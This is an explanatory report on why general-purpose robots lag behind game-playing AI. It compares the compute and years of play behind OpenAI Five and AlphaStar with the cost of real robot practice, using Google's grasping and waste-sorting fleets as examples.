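# Why general-purpose robots have lagged behind game-playing AI: the cost of experience in games and in the physical world

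## What is being compared, and in which units

General-purpose robots are meant to do many kinds of physical work in places not set up for them. As of late 2026, none can reliably do ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home, although AI programs reached the top level of two very difficult video games seven years earlier. One explanation is the cost of experience. A program that learns by practice needs a great deal of it, and practice is far cheaper in a game than with a physical machine. We can partly test this explanation with arithmetic, but first we need to define some terms.

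The game results date from 2019. On 13 April, OpenAI Five, a program built by OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that it was the first AI system to defeat the world champions of an esport. In October, AlphaStar, a program that plays the war game StarCraft II, reached the top league of human players, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019).

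Robots have achieved nothing comparable. In September 2026 the American company Figure published a test of its humanoid robots in 30 homes. The robots completed 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, as Salvador reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). The homes and objects were unfamiliar, but Figure had already trained the robots on all three chores elsewhere, according to the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技 in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Liu Shaoshan, who heads a robotics centre in Shenzhen, judged the result clearly short of the reliability a commercial product needs, as 龚 reported in *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (2026).

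Most robots at work today are not general-purpose. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) gives the example of a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Engineers program the motion once, and the arm succeeds because the factory is set up to bring every frame to the same spot. A home keeps changing, and its owner will not want to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet. A general-purpose robot therefore needs transfer above all, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. It does not have to look like a person, and it does not have to be fast if it works while its owner is out.

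This makes the comparison with games uneven. OpenAI Five played one game, with only 17 of the 117 heroes then available. When the game's publisher released a new version, OpenAI had to adapt the program and train it further, on one occasion eight days before the match against the champions. For a household robot, every new home is a change comparable to a new version of the game. Part of the gap between the two achievements therefore comes from the range of situations each system must handle, and would remain even if practice were as easy to get in the physical world as in games.

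### How an agent learns

An agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses actions and improves with training. Its environment is the game, physics simulator or physical world it acts in. Its policy is the trained network that turns observations into actions. An interaction, or timestep, is one cycle of observing, acting and seeing the result.

Suppose a robot gripper has to lift a full mug and can squeeze it either lightly or firmly. Its policy has one adjustable number, θ, which sets the probability of a firm squeeze, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start θ is 0, so p is 0.5.

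1. Observe: the camera delivers an image of the mug.
2. Act: the policy draws an action at random according to its probabilities. This time it is a firm squeeze.
3. Receive a reward: the mug rises, which scores 1. A slip would have scored 0.
4. Adjust: the training program compares the reward with the score it expected, here 0.5. The result was better than expected by 0.5, so the program makes the same action more likely. A standard rule adds to θ the surplus multiplied by (1 − p), which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability of a firm squeeze rises to 0.56.

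On the next try the gripper happens to squeeze lightly, and the mug slips. The reward is 0, which is 0.5 below expectation. For a light squeeze the rule multiplies the surplus by −p, so θ changes by (−0.5) × (−0.56) = 0.28, about as much as it did after the success. The probability of a firm squeeze rises again, to 0.63.

The method here is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error using a reward signal. The agent receives a numerical reward after it acts, but isn't told which action was right. It needs so much experience because it has to try things repeatedly to find out what the reward depends on.

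OpenAI Five ran the same loop on a far larger scale, with a network of about 159 million adjustable numbers. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the agent acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. At each timestep it received some 16,000 values describing the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. A 45-minute game lasts roughly 20,000 timesteps. If the only reward had been for the final win or loss, the agent would have had a single number as feedback on all of them. Berner and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards during the game for events such as collecting resources, and found these important for successful training.

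Games between two sides also permit self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the idea to a checkers program of the 1950s. Because the opponent is always equally strong, a small improvement shows up at once in the results, and the agent never runs out of suitable opponents. Housework has no opponent, so a robot folding towels cannot get steadily harder exercises by playing a copy of itself, and someone has to devise them.

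Imitation learning instead uses recorded behaviour to train a network to predict what a person did next from what that person saw. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained AlphaStar this way on replays of human games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of human players, and reinforcement learning against a league of other agents then took it above 99.8%. Imitation helped the later reinforcement learning because the human games contained strategies thousands of steps long that random trial would almost never have found.

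Those replays were a by-product of people playing StarCraft. Most robot demonstrations have to be made specifically for training, often by teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely. The company Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI (2026).

### Compute, experience and environment cost

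Three quantities carry the comparison between games and robots.

Training compute is the total arithmetic spent on training, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The same letters with "per second" attached describe the speed of a computer, and the two are easy to confuse. Research papers often use a unit that combines speed with time, the petaflop/s-day, which is a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day:

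1 petaflop/s-day = 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Berner and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI Five took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, with a range of 6.2 × 10²² to 7.1 × 10²².

Experience is the amount of practice, counted either in interactions or in years of play. The conversion between the two depends on how often an agent acts. At OpenAI Five's rate of 7.5 timesteps a second, one year of Dota 2 played day and night contains about 237 million interactions. A robot whose policy issued fifty commands a second would log almost seven times as many interactions in an hour as OpenAI Five did, without having seen any more of the world. Years are therefore the safer unit for comparing a game with a robot, while interactions are the natural unit for comparing two learners in the same environment.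 Counts for team games also depend on whether each player is counted separately. Each OpenAI Five timestep covered five heroes, each controlled by its own copy of the network, so counting by hero gives five times as many interactions as counting by game.

Environment cost is what one interaction costs in computing, machinery and labour, excluding the cost of training the network. OpenAI's system ran the games on ordinary processors and used separate groups of machines with graphics chips to select the actions and adjust the network. The environment cost is the cost of running the games. For a robot, it includes the robot itself, repairs, floor space, and the wages of whoever watches over it.

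To a first approximation the quantities combine like this:

total cost = (training compute × price per FLOP) + (interactions × environment cost)

Moving an agent from a game to a robot need not change the first term much if the network and the amount of practice stay the same, but the second term grows in proportion to the environment cost. A high cost per interaction matters little if the agent needs few interactions and a great deal if it needs billions. Sample efficiency, meaning how few interactions a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, therefore matters as much as the cost of each interaction.

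### What a game supplies

Environment cost is low in games for several reasons, which are worth separating because a substitute for real-world experience may provide some of these advantages but not others.

A game engine gives an AI an exact copy of the task. OpenAI Five trained in the same engine that the champions played on, so the game worked the same way in training and in the match. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that the celebrated game results had all come from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". A physics simulator gives a robot only an approximation. Finn gave the example of screwing the cap on a bottle, where simulators missed details of how the surfaces touch and the robot also needed real practice.

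Games also have built-in scoring. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess and similar board games, trained on a reward of plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. Making a bed has no built-in score, so Figure had to write the rules for its test. According to 腾讯科技, all 13 to 15 toys had to be put away, and the pillow and the corners of the cover had to be drawn up to the top third of the bed and lie flat. An attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. A person or another program must then apply such rules to each attempt. The advantage of games is real but limited, since OpenAI's researchers also designed most of their reward signals by hand, although the game engine already tracked every quantity they wanted to reward.

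A new game can start from a clean state as soon as the last one ends, but after a robot tidies a room, someone has to mess it up again before the next attempt. Figure set out the objects afresh before each of its trials and used the same starting conditions for every policy it compared. This is tedious for a test of a few hundred trials, and for millions of practice attempts it would require labor on an industrial scale.

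OpenAI accumulated Dota 2 experience quickly by running many games at once. Berner and colleagues ran each training game at about half normal speed, because the same machines could then hold slightly more than twice as many games. Ten thousand games at half speed yield five thousand hours of play per hour of real time. Robots can also practise in parallel, but each additional stream of experience requires another robot, space for it and a person to look after it.

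Finally, failure in a game does no physical damage. Trial and error produces mostly errors, especially early on, but nothing needs repair when a hero dies in Dota 2. Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at MIT, recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that earlier attempts at reinforcement learning on robots with conventional motors tended to end with a broken robot. Springier motors have since made falls much less destructive, but they don't protect a glass the robot drops, or a child or pet that wanders into its path.

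### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, before either game agent existed, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had an immense time to refine seeing and moving but very little to refine abstract thought, so the older skills only look simple. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything, and reads it as a statement about which problems AI researchers have found worth their time. Lambert points out in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* (2023) that the paradox is an observation, not a mechanism. It gives engineers no quantity to measure or reduce, and nobody can use it to work out how long robots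 will lag. The cost of experience is a possible mechanism, and evidence could count against it. If robots with ample practice still failed at housework, the lag would need another explanation.

The first step is to count the compute and years of play that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used, and the second is to estimate what the same amount of experience would cost with robots. That estimate assumes a robot would learn as slowly as the game agents did, so it needs correcting for sample efficiency. The next step is to account for substitutes for real trial and error, such as simulation and human demonstrations, which are cheaper but less faithful. The remaining cost can then be tested against other explanations for the lag, such as inadequate hardware, before it is used to forecast how the price of physical skill will change with scale.

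## Counting the compute and play behind OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in training, and the twelve agents behind AlphaStar played a combined total of roughly 13,000 years of StarCraft II. OpenAI published the first figure, and the second is calculated from settings DeepMind published. Both figures depend on what counts as play, and neither covers everything the two companies paid for.

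### The machines behind OpenAI Five

The training run began on 30 June 2018 with a network of 43 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a policy. In late August, days after the agent lost both its games at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship, OpenAI enlarged the network to 157 million parameters, close to the final 159 million. The run used ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics chips (GPUs) on Google's cloud. Berner and colleagues divide the machines into four groups, whose sizes changed during the project.

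| Group | Job | Number | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout machines | Run the games | 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs | about 30% |
| Forward-pass machines | Choose the actions | 500 to 1,440 GPUs | about 30% |
| Optimizers | Adjust the network | 480 to 1,536 GPUs | about 30% |
| Controller | Stores the current network | not listed | part of the last 10% |

Data moved between them in a loop:

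1. A rollout machine runs a game. At every timestep it sends the heroes' observations to a forward-pass GPU.
2. That GPU holds a copy of the policy. It handles about 60 requests together and sends back the actions. The game keeps running in the meantime, so each action responds to the situation one timestep earlier.
3. After 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds of play, the rollout machine sends its record to an optimizer, which keeps it in a buffer.
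4. Each optimizer draws 120 samples of 16 consecutive timesteps from its buffer and calculates how the network should change. The optimizers average their results and all make the same adjustment. With 1,536 of them, one adjustment draws on 1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120 timesteps.
5. After 32 adjustments the optimizers send the new network to the controller, and the forward-pass GPUs fetch it from there.

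The whole loop took a minute or two. In an early design, the rollout machines finished an entire game before sending any data, so the data could be several hours old when it reached the optimizers. By then the network had changed thousands of times, and adjustments based on the old version's moves were often useless or harmful. Even a delay of a few minutes slowed training considerably. The method therefore needed a constant supply of new games as well as a large number of them in total.

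OpenAI also used more play to shorten training. In tests on the early part of training, a batch eight times larger reached the same skill with about 2.5 times fewer adjustments. Each adjustment used eight times the data, so total play rose about 3.2-fold. That trade-off is worthwhile when more play only means renting more processors. Berner and colleagues suspected that the trade-off improved later in training but did not test this.

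The published compute figure, 770 petaflop/s-days, covers only the optimizers. It is the product of the number of adjustments, the number of GPUs, and the arithmetic each GPU did per adjustment. It excludes choosing the actions and running the games, which together took about 60% of the money. Running the games alone cost about as much as the learning, so the environment was already a large expense for OpenAI Five. Dota 2 is a heavy program by the standards of game research. According to OpenAI (2018), its logic takes milliseconds to advance one frame, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go engine.

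### How many years it played

Berner and colleagues give the pace of learning as about two million timesteps every two seconds. They also state that the agent trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and abandoned changes. At 7.5 timesteps per second of play, this gives:

1,000,000 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 133,000 seconds of play per second of training

133,000 × 180 days ≈ 24 million days ≈ 66,000 years

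OpenAI (2019) reported 45,000 years of play, at an average of 250 years a day, evidently over the same 180 days (250 × 180 = 45,000). The estimate from the paper is almost 50% higher, for at least two reasons. First, a million timesteps a second is a round figure for a system whose batches varied between one and three million timesteps. Second, the optimizers sometimes drew the same timestep more than once (on average between 0.8 and 2.7 times, depending on the period), so they could process more timesteps than the agent had played.

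Two other checks support the published total. By 5 April 2019 the run had completed 220,076 rounds of 32 adjustments, or about seven million adjustments. That would amount to 29,000 years of play if every batch had been the smallest size OpenAI used, and 94,000 years if every batch had been the largest. The hardware is also consistent with the total. Playing 250 years a day takes about 91,000 simultaneous games at normal speed, or 183,000 at the half speed OpenAI used, which is roughly one game per CPU at the system's largest size.

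The 45,000 years of play amount to about 10¹³ (ten trillion) interactions, counting each timestep as one. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) counted each hero's play separately, which turned an early rate of 180 years a day into 900. Counted that way, the final total would be 225,000 years. The smaller figure is the more cautious one to compare with a robot's experience, because a year of one robot's work produces one stream of actions, while a year of Dota 2 produces at least five.

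### What it achieved, and within what limits

OpenAI Five beat the champions, a team called OG, by two games to none, in 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI then let anyone play against it online from 18 to 21 April 2019, to see whether unusual tactics would expose weaknesses that a single match had not. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams.

That percentage includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some of them before play started. Without these, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%, so the abandoned games barely affect the result. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

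The restriction to 17 of the 117 heroes matters more. OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the added heroes, but it was not improving fast enough to play them at a professional level in time for the match. OpenAI could not say whether the network was too small or the new heroes needed more practice. In a separate experiment, training with 80 heroes slowed progress by only about 20%, but Berner and colleagues ran it only through the earliest stage of training, far below professional skill. It is therefore unclear whether the agent could have mastered the full game with a similar amount of training.

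OpenAI's staff scripted some of OpenAI Five's decisions instead of having it learn them. Fixed rules determined which items to buy, in what order each hero improved its abilities, which items to hold in reserve, and how to steer the courier that delivers purchases. OpenAI also removed a few items that let one player control several units at once. The researchers thought the agent would have played better with control over more of these decisions, but it had already beaten the champions without that control.

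### Rerun and the price of research

During the ten months of training, OpenAI adapted the agent to new versions of the game and kept adding items, actions and observations. Starting from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so the team moved what the old network had learned into a new one, a procedure they called surgery and performed more than twenty times. When they added an observation, for example, they set the weights on the new input's connections to zero, so that the new network at first behaved exactly like the old one and could then learn to use the new information.

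To test how much compute the method had saved, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch between 18 May and 12 July 2019, using the final versions of the game, network and code. Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original's compute. It won over 98% of its games against the original and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training.

Rerun's play can be estimated in the same way. It reached its 54,000th round of adjustments after 42 days with a batch of 983,040 timesteps, which corresponds to about 7,200 years of play. At that pace it would have reached 9,400 years by the end of its 55 days. Scaling down the original's 45,000 years in proportion to compute gives a similar figure, 8,800 years. A clean run to a level above the world champions therefore took around 9,000 years of play with the methods of 2019.

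Rerun could not have come first, because its settings came out of the first run. The fivefold difference is roughly the compute OpenAI used to find out what worked. It is an underestimate, because the 770 petaflop/s-days leave out side experiments and everything before the team last started afresh. Berner and colleagues calculated that a run of Rerun's length after each of the twenty major surgeries would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40.

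Rerun's figure shows how much training is needed to repeat a known method, while the original run's larger figure comes closer to how much is needed to discover one. No one has a method for general housework yet, so the larger figure is the better guide to what a first success with robots might take.

### AlphaStar's two versions

DeepMind presented two versions of AlphaStar in 2019, and their figures are easy to mix up.

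The January version played only one of StarCraft II's three races, the Protoss, on a single map. Each agent trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks) and experienced up to 200 years of play, according to DeepMind. AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz by five games to none each. Wünsch normally played a different race, while Komincz was one of the strongest players in the world. In those matches, AlphaStar could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a human player has to move a camera. Komincz then won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to move the camera and had trained for only seven days.

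The October version is the one that reached the top league. It played all three races, viewed the game through its in-game camera, and could take no more than 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind also restarted training from agents that had only imitated people, and carried over no agents from the earlier experiments.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, then from 16,000 games won by very strong players. At about ten minutes a game, the larger collection amounts to some 18 years of StarCraft.

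The league that followed had twelve agents. A StarCraft agent trained only by self-play tends to cycle through strategies, as it would in rock-paper-scissors, because it forgets how to beat older versions of itself as it learns to beat the latest one. Three main agents, one for each race, therefore played against themselves and against saved copies of every earlier player, with more games against those they found hardest to beat. Three "main exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. By the end, the league held almost 900 saved players.

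Each of the twelve agents had its own set of machines, arranged much like OpenAI's. Vinyals and colleagues report that each agent ran 16,000 matches at once, using about 4,200 processor cores, 16 TPUs to choose actions and another 16 to adjust the network. The whole league ran 192,000 matches at once for 44 days.

We can estimate how many years of play each AlphaStar agent trained on from its training speed and the game time between observations. Each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second and the system replayed its data twice, which suggests 25,000 new steps a second. An average of 0.37 seconds of game time passed between observations.

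25,000 × 0.37 ≈ 9,250 seconds of play per second of training

9,250 × 44 days ≈ 407,000 days ≈ 1,100 years per agent

1,100 × 12 agents ≈ 13,000 years for the league

We can check the October estimate against the January version, which played 200 years of games in 14 days, or about 14 years a day, on 16 TPUs. The October estimate is 25 years a day on 32 TPUs, a little less than double the January rate.

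The 18 years of human games are a tiny amount beside this, but AlphaStar depended on them. Vinyals and colleagues trained simplified agents on one map and one race for 10¹⁰ steps, about 117 years of play, and rated them on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0. With all the uses of human data, the agent scored 1,540. Without any, it scored 149, well below the 418 of the weakest built-in opponent they tested. An agent that only imitated people, with no reinforcement learning, reached 936. More play might eventually have closed the gap, but at this budget, imitating a small set of human games worked better than a century of trial and error without them. OpenAI Five learned without human games, helped by its hand-designed rewards.

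| | OpenAI Five | Rerun | AlphaStar, January 2019 | AlphaStar, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of training | 180 | 55 | 14 | 44 |
| Years of play | 45,000 | about 9,000 (estimate) | up to 200 per agent | about 1,100 per agent, 13,000 in all (estimate) |
| Training compute, FLOP | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² | no figure | 1.1 × 10²³ |

The compute figure for the October version comes from the research group Epoch AI. It is about 1.6 times the figure for OpenAI Five, although the league played less than a third as many years. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's total leaves out the chips that chose the actions, and half of AlphaStar's TPUs did that job. Still, it shows that compute doesn't always rise with years of play. An agent can use more compute on each moment of experience, which is attractive when experience is harder to get than compute.

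### The $3.2 million estimate

The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) put a price on the October version by multiplying the number of TPUs by the training time and by Google's public rental price:

384 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours × $8 = $3,244,032

The number of chips is right, since twelve agents with 32 TPUs each make 384. The $8 bought an hour on an eight-core unit, the same unit that DeepMind counted. But this is what an outside customer would have paid at list price. DeepMind and Google have the same parent company, and The Register itself assumed a steep discount.

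The sum also omits the roughly 50,000 processor cores that ran the matches, the first stage of training on human games, and every experiment before the final run. At OpenAI, running the games cost about as much as either group of GPUs, so the cost of the processor cores alone could be substantial. The estimate is probably higher than what DeepMind spent on these chips and lower than what an outsider would have had to pay to repeat the work. It is still good enough to show that the chip bill for a league that practised for thousands of years was in the low millions of dollars.

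### What the agents did not have to see

Both agents learned to play using structured data from the game instead of the picture on the screen. OpenAI Five read the position, health and other properties of up to 189 units as numbers. AlphaStar received a similar list of units and an overview map. Its camera changed which details the list contained, but the agent did not have to recognise a unit from its appearance.

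Berner and colleagues said they made this choice because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game was infeasible, as it would have required many times more compute. In June 2018, when the optimizers were using 256 GPUs, OpenAI estimated that drawing the images alone would require thousands of GPUs.

A robot gets no such list. It has camera images and readings from its joints, and it must use them to work out that a white patch is a mug, where the handle is and whether the mug is full. Rendering the images takes compute in a simulated kitchen, though not in a real one. In both cases, the network needs additional compute and experience to learn to interpret them. The totals for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar therefore probably understate what the same methods would have needed with a camera's view of the game.

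Direct access to the game also let DeepMind train AlphaStar with information about the opponent's hidden units. Only the part of the network that predicts the winner used this information, which made it easier to judge whether a move had turned out better than expected. The agent did not need it when playing people. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. This method requires a complete computer record of the situation, which does not exist for a real room.

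The engine also let OpenAI alter the game to make it easier to learn. Dota 2 contains a powerful creature called Roshan that beginners cannot kill. An agent that loses to it every time learns to stay away and never discovers the reward for winning. OpenAI therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that even a weak team sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also varied the heroes' starting strength, speed and gold to prepare the agent for unfamiliar situations. These changes take a few lines of code in a game, whereas making a real wardrobe lighter for a robot learning to move it would require physically rebuilding the wardrobe.

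Two days after OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI wrote that the amount of experience its method required could be impractical outside a game or a simulation. It added that this limitation might be less serious than it sounded, because the same training system had taught a robotic hand to turn a block using only simulated experience. In a later paper, Berner and colleagues hypothesised that the method would work in other environments, provided they were contests between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss and could be "simulated in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances".

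## Pricing an hour of experience in a game and on a robot

An hour of Dota 2 probably cost OpenAI between one and ten cents to run. An hour of practice on a real robot arm costs about $10 if one person can look after several arms, and nearly $40 if each arm needs its own attendant. Giving robots as much practice as OpenAI Five had would cost between $4 billion and $15 billion, and 1,000 robots would need 54 years to complete it. These are estimates, and different assumptions can change them several-fold.

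### An hour of Dota 2

OpenAI paid for little besides processor time. Each processor ran roughly one game at half of real-time speed, so an hour of play took about two processor-hours. An estimate from the machine counts is similar. Between 80,000 and 172,800 processors running for 180 days supply 350 to 750 million processor-hours. The 45,000 years of play equal 394 million hours, so each hour took 0.9 to 1.9 processor-hours.

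OpenAI has not published what it paid. If a rented processor cost between one and five cents an hour, an hour of Dota 2 cost between one and ten cents, and all the games together cost between $3.5 million and $37 million. The lower end is more likely. Berner and colleagues say OpenAI spent about as much on the processors as on the GPUs that adjusted the network, and it had around 110 processors for each of those GPUs. If each processor cost five cents an hour, each GPU would have cost over $5 an hour, a high price in 2018.

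### An hour on a robot

The robot itself is a small part of the cost of a robot-hour. A buying guide from the vendor Robotics Center (2026) lists two arms common in research laboratories, the Franka FR3 and the UR5e, at about $30,000 and $25,000. According to Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, each station also needs $800 to $4,000 in cameras and $500 to $3,000 in tables and fixtures. Many jurisdictions require a safety enclosure, which costs $1,000 to $8,000, around fast arms that handle more than a kilogram. A start-up's pitch on Y Combinator puts the price of a complete robot set up for teleoperation at $40,000 or more.

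If a station costs $40,000 and runs 20 hours a day for three years, it provides 21,900 hours at about $1.80 each. The prices come from companies with something to sell, and they are inconsistent. Robotics Center's *Why Cost Tracking Matters*, for example, puts an older Franka arm at $50,000. But at this rate of use, a $20,000 error in the arm's price changes the hourly cost by less than a dollar.

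Labour matters much more. Robotics Center puts the wages of American teleoperators at $20 to $50 an hour, plus 30–40% for benefits and payroll tax, so an employer pays $26 to $70. A robot that learns by trial and error doesn't need a person to steer it, but someone still has to free jammed grippers and pick up dropped objects. If that person costs $35 an hour and looks after five robots, labour costs $7 per robot-hour.

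The Robot Report says that the industry recruits mostly in lower-wage economies. The Chinese company AgiBot employs 200 operators at a data factory in Shanghai that runs 17 hours a day, according to a Reuters report cited by the website Live in the Future. The website guesses that they cost $6 an hour, somewhat above the $4.40 it gives for local machine operators. Its figure of $5.3 million for the factory's annual wage bill is probably too high, because it assumes that every operator works all 17 hours. If the operators split the day into two shifts, the bill would be half that.

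| Cost of one robot-hour | US, one attendant for five robots | US, one attendant per robot | Shanghai, one attendant per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and station | $1.80 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Attendant | $7 | $35 | $6 |
| Space, power and spare parts (assumed) | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Total | about $10 | about $38 | about $9 |

The online guide *Data Collection for Embodied AI*, from Essentials of EAI Research, prices an hour of real robot time at $10 to $100. The totals above are in the lower half of that range or just below it, partly because they leave out the cost of the engineers who keep the system running.

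A robot-hour also contains less than an hour of practice, because a person or machine has to reset the scene after each attempt. Estimates of this kind often leave out these resets. Suppose a task lasts two minutes and the station costs $3 an hour without labour. If a person paid $35 an hour then spends two minutes resetting the scene, each attempt costs 20 cents in station time and $1.17 in labour. An hour of practice takes thirty attempts and costs $41. If a machine could reset the scene in ten seconds, the same hour of practice would cost a little over $3. Engineers can build such a machine for a bin of small objects, but nobody has built one that can unmake a bed and scatter toys around a living room.

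Physical experience accumulates slowly even when a person controls the robot. Robotics Center's *Why Real Robot Data Beats Simulation* reports 20 to 35 demonstrations an hour for tabletop tasks. Another vendor, Claru, reports 20 to 40 successful demonstrations an hour for experienced operators in *Teleoperation Training Data*. At these rates, each demonstration occupies a station for 1.5 to 3 minutes and costs about $1 to $2 at $38 an hour.

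### Google's robot fleets

Google and its sister company Everyday Robots have made the best-documented attempts at large-scale trial and error on real robots. They started with grasping, the task that is easiest to reset. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a row of robot arms that practised picking household and office objects out of metal bins. Between six and fourteen arms worked at a time, and they made over 800,000 attempts in two months.

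The bins had sloping sides so that objects would not get stuck in the corners, and an arm reset the scene by dropping what it had picked up. It also scored its own grasps by checking whether its fingers had failed to close fully, which suggested that something was between them, and by comparing pictures of the bin from before and after the drop. People only had to change the objects and turn the system on.

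At first the arms moved at random, and 10% to 30% of their attempts succeeded. The researchers trained a network to predict from a camera image whether a movement would end in a successful grasp, then let the arms choose movements that the network rated highly. By the end about 70% of the practice attempts succeeded. In a test of 100 attempts on unfamiliar objects, the trained system failed 20% of the time, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system. The grippers wore down unevenly over the months, so the arms gradually became less alike, which doesn't happen to copies of a game.

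*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used full reinforcement learning on seven arms. Each arm was now rewarded only at the end of an attempt, if it held an object above a certain height, and before then it could push things apart or adjust its grip. Random movements would rarely have earned a reward, so a simple scripted routine made the first attempts, succeeding in 15–30% of them. The arms collected 580,000 grasps over four months. A policy trained on these picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of attempts, and after another 28,000 grasps, made with the latest version of the policy, it reached 96%. The 2016 method reached 78% on the same test.

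The paper gives the total practice as about 800 robot-hours, which works out at five seconds a grasp. That looks too short, because a similar attempt with the same type of arm three years later took about 25 seconds, including the reset. At that pace, 580,000 grasps would take 4,000 hours. The 800 hours may leave out some of the time between attempts.

The 25-second figure comes from *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021), which extended the method to twelve tasks, such as lifting a toy carrot or putting food on a particular part of a plate. After each attempt, a motorised hinge between two bins shuffled the contents and tipped them back to the starting side. Scoring was harder because a gripper's sensors cannot distinguish a carrot from a sausage. The team labelled about 5,000 images per task to train a separate network that scored attempts from the final camera images. The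 finished policy succeeded in 89% of attempts at lifting an arbitrary object, the skill that had received four-fifths of the practice, but averaged 58% over all twelve tasks.

In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) moved from bins on a bench to waste stations in offices. Mobile robots had to find items in the wrong bin and move them to the right one. Twenty robots practised in "robot classrooms", where people reshuffled the rubbish several times a day and labelled each attempt as a success or failure. The project collected 540,000 of these attempts. To prevent damage, the control software kept each arm within a box around the bins and stopped all motion if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object. The final system, which had also practised in simulation, sorted 84% of misplaced objects in the test scenes.

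| Project | Robots | Calendar time | Attempts | Robot-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping farm, 2016 | 6–14 | 2 months | over 800,000 | no figure | 80% of grasps |
| QT-Opt, 2018 | 7 | 4 months | 608,000 | about 800 (perhaps 4,000) | 96% of grasps |
| MT-Opt, 2021 | 6–7 | 16 months | nearly 800,000 | about 5,600 (estimate) | 58% average over 12 tasks |
| Waste sorting, 2023 | 20–23 | 24 months | over 570,000 | 9,527 | 84% of misplaced objects |

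The success rates are not comparable across rows because the tasks got harder, so the hours are more informative. The largest total, 9,527 hours, is 1.1 years of experience, and OpenAI Five had about 41,000 times as much. The waste-sorting robots chose one action a second, so they made at most 34 million decisions in two years, while OpenAI Five made about ten trillion.

These fleets also spent most of their time not practising. Kalashnikov and colleagues give a full rate of about 23,000 attempts a day for seven arms. At that rate, MT-Opt's 800,000 attempts would have taken 35 days, but they took 16 months, so the robots did about 7% of the practice they could have done. The pandemic interrupted the work, the robots moved to a new laboratory, and the team kept changing its methods. An arm that costs $45 a day to own costs less than $2 for each hour of practice if it never stops, and about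 $27 if it practises 7% of the time.

Putting robots to useful work does not solve this by itself. The waste-sorting fleet served 30 stations in three office buildings, where the occupants supplied new rubbish for free, but the robots could practise only when there was something to sort. Herzog and colleagues count 3,803 visits to stations in 14 months, or about nine a day for the whole fleet, and these produced only 32,500 of the attempts. The robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53% in one early period, when the pandemic kept many people at home, and by 39% when people came back with a greater variety of rubbish. Working in the offices gave the robots more varied rubbish to sort than the classrooms did, but far less practice.

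### 45,000 years at robot prices

This calculation of the cost of giving a robot as much practice as OpenAI Five had uses 1,000 robots that each work 20 hours a day, at the lower American price of $10 an hour.

45,000 years × 8,760 hours ≈ 394 million hours

394 million ÷ (1,000 robots × 20 hours × 365 days) ≈ 54 years

394 million × $10 ≈ $3.9 billion

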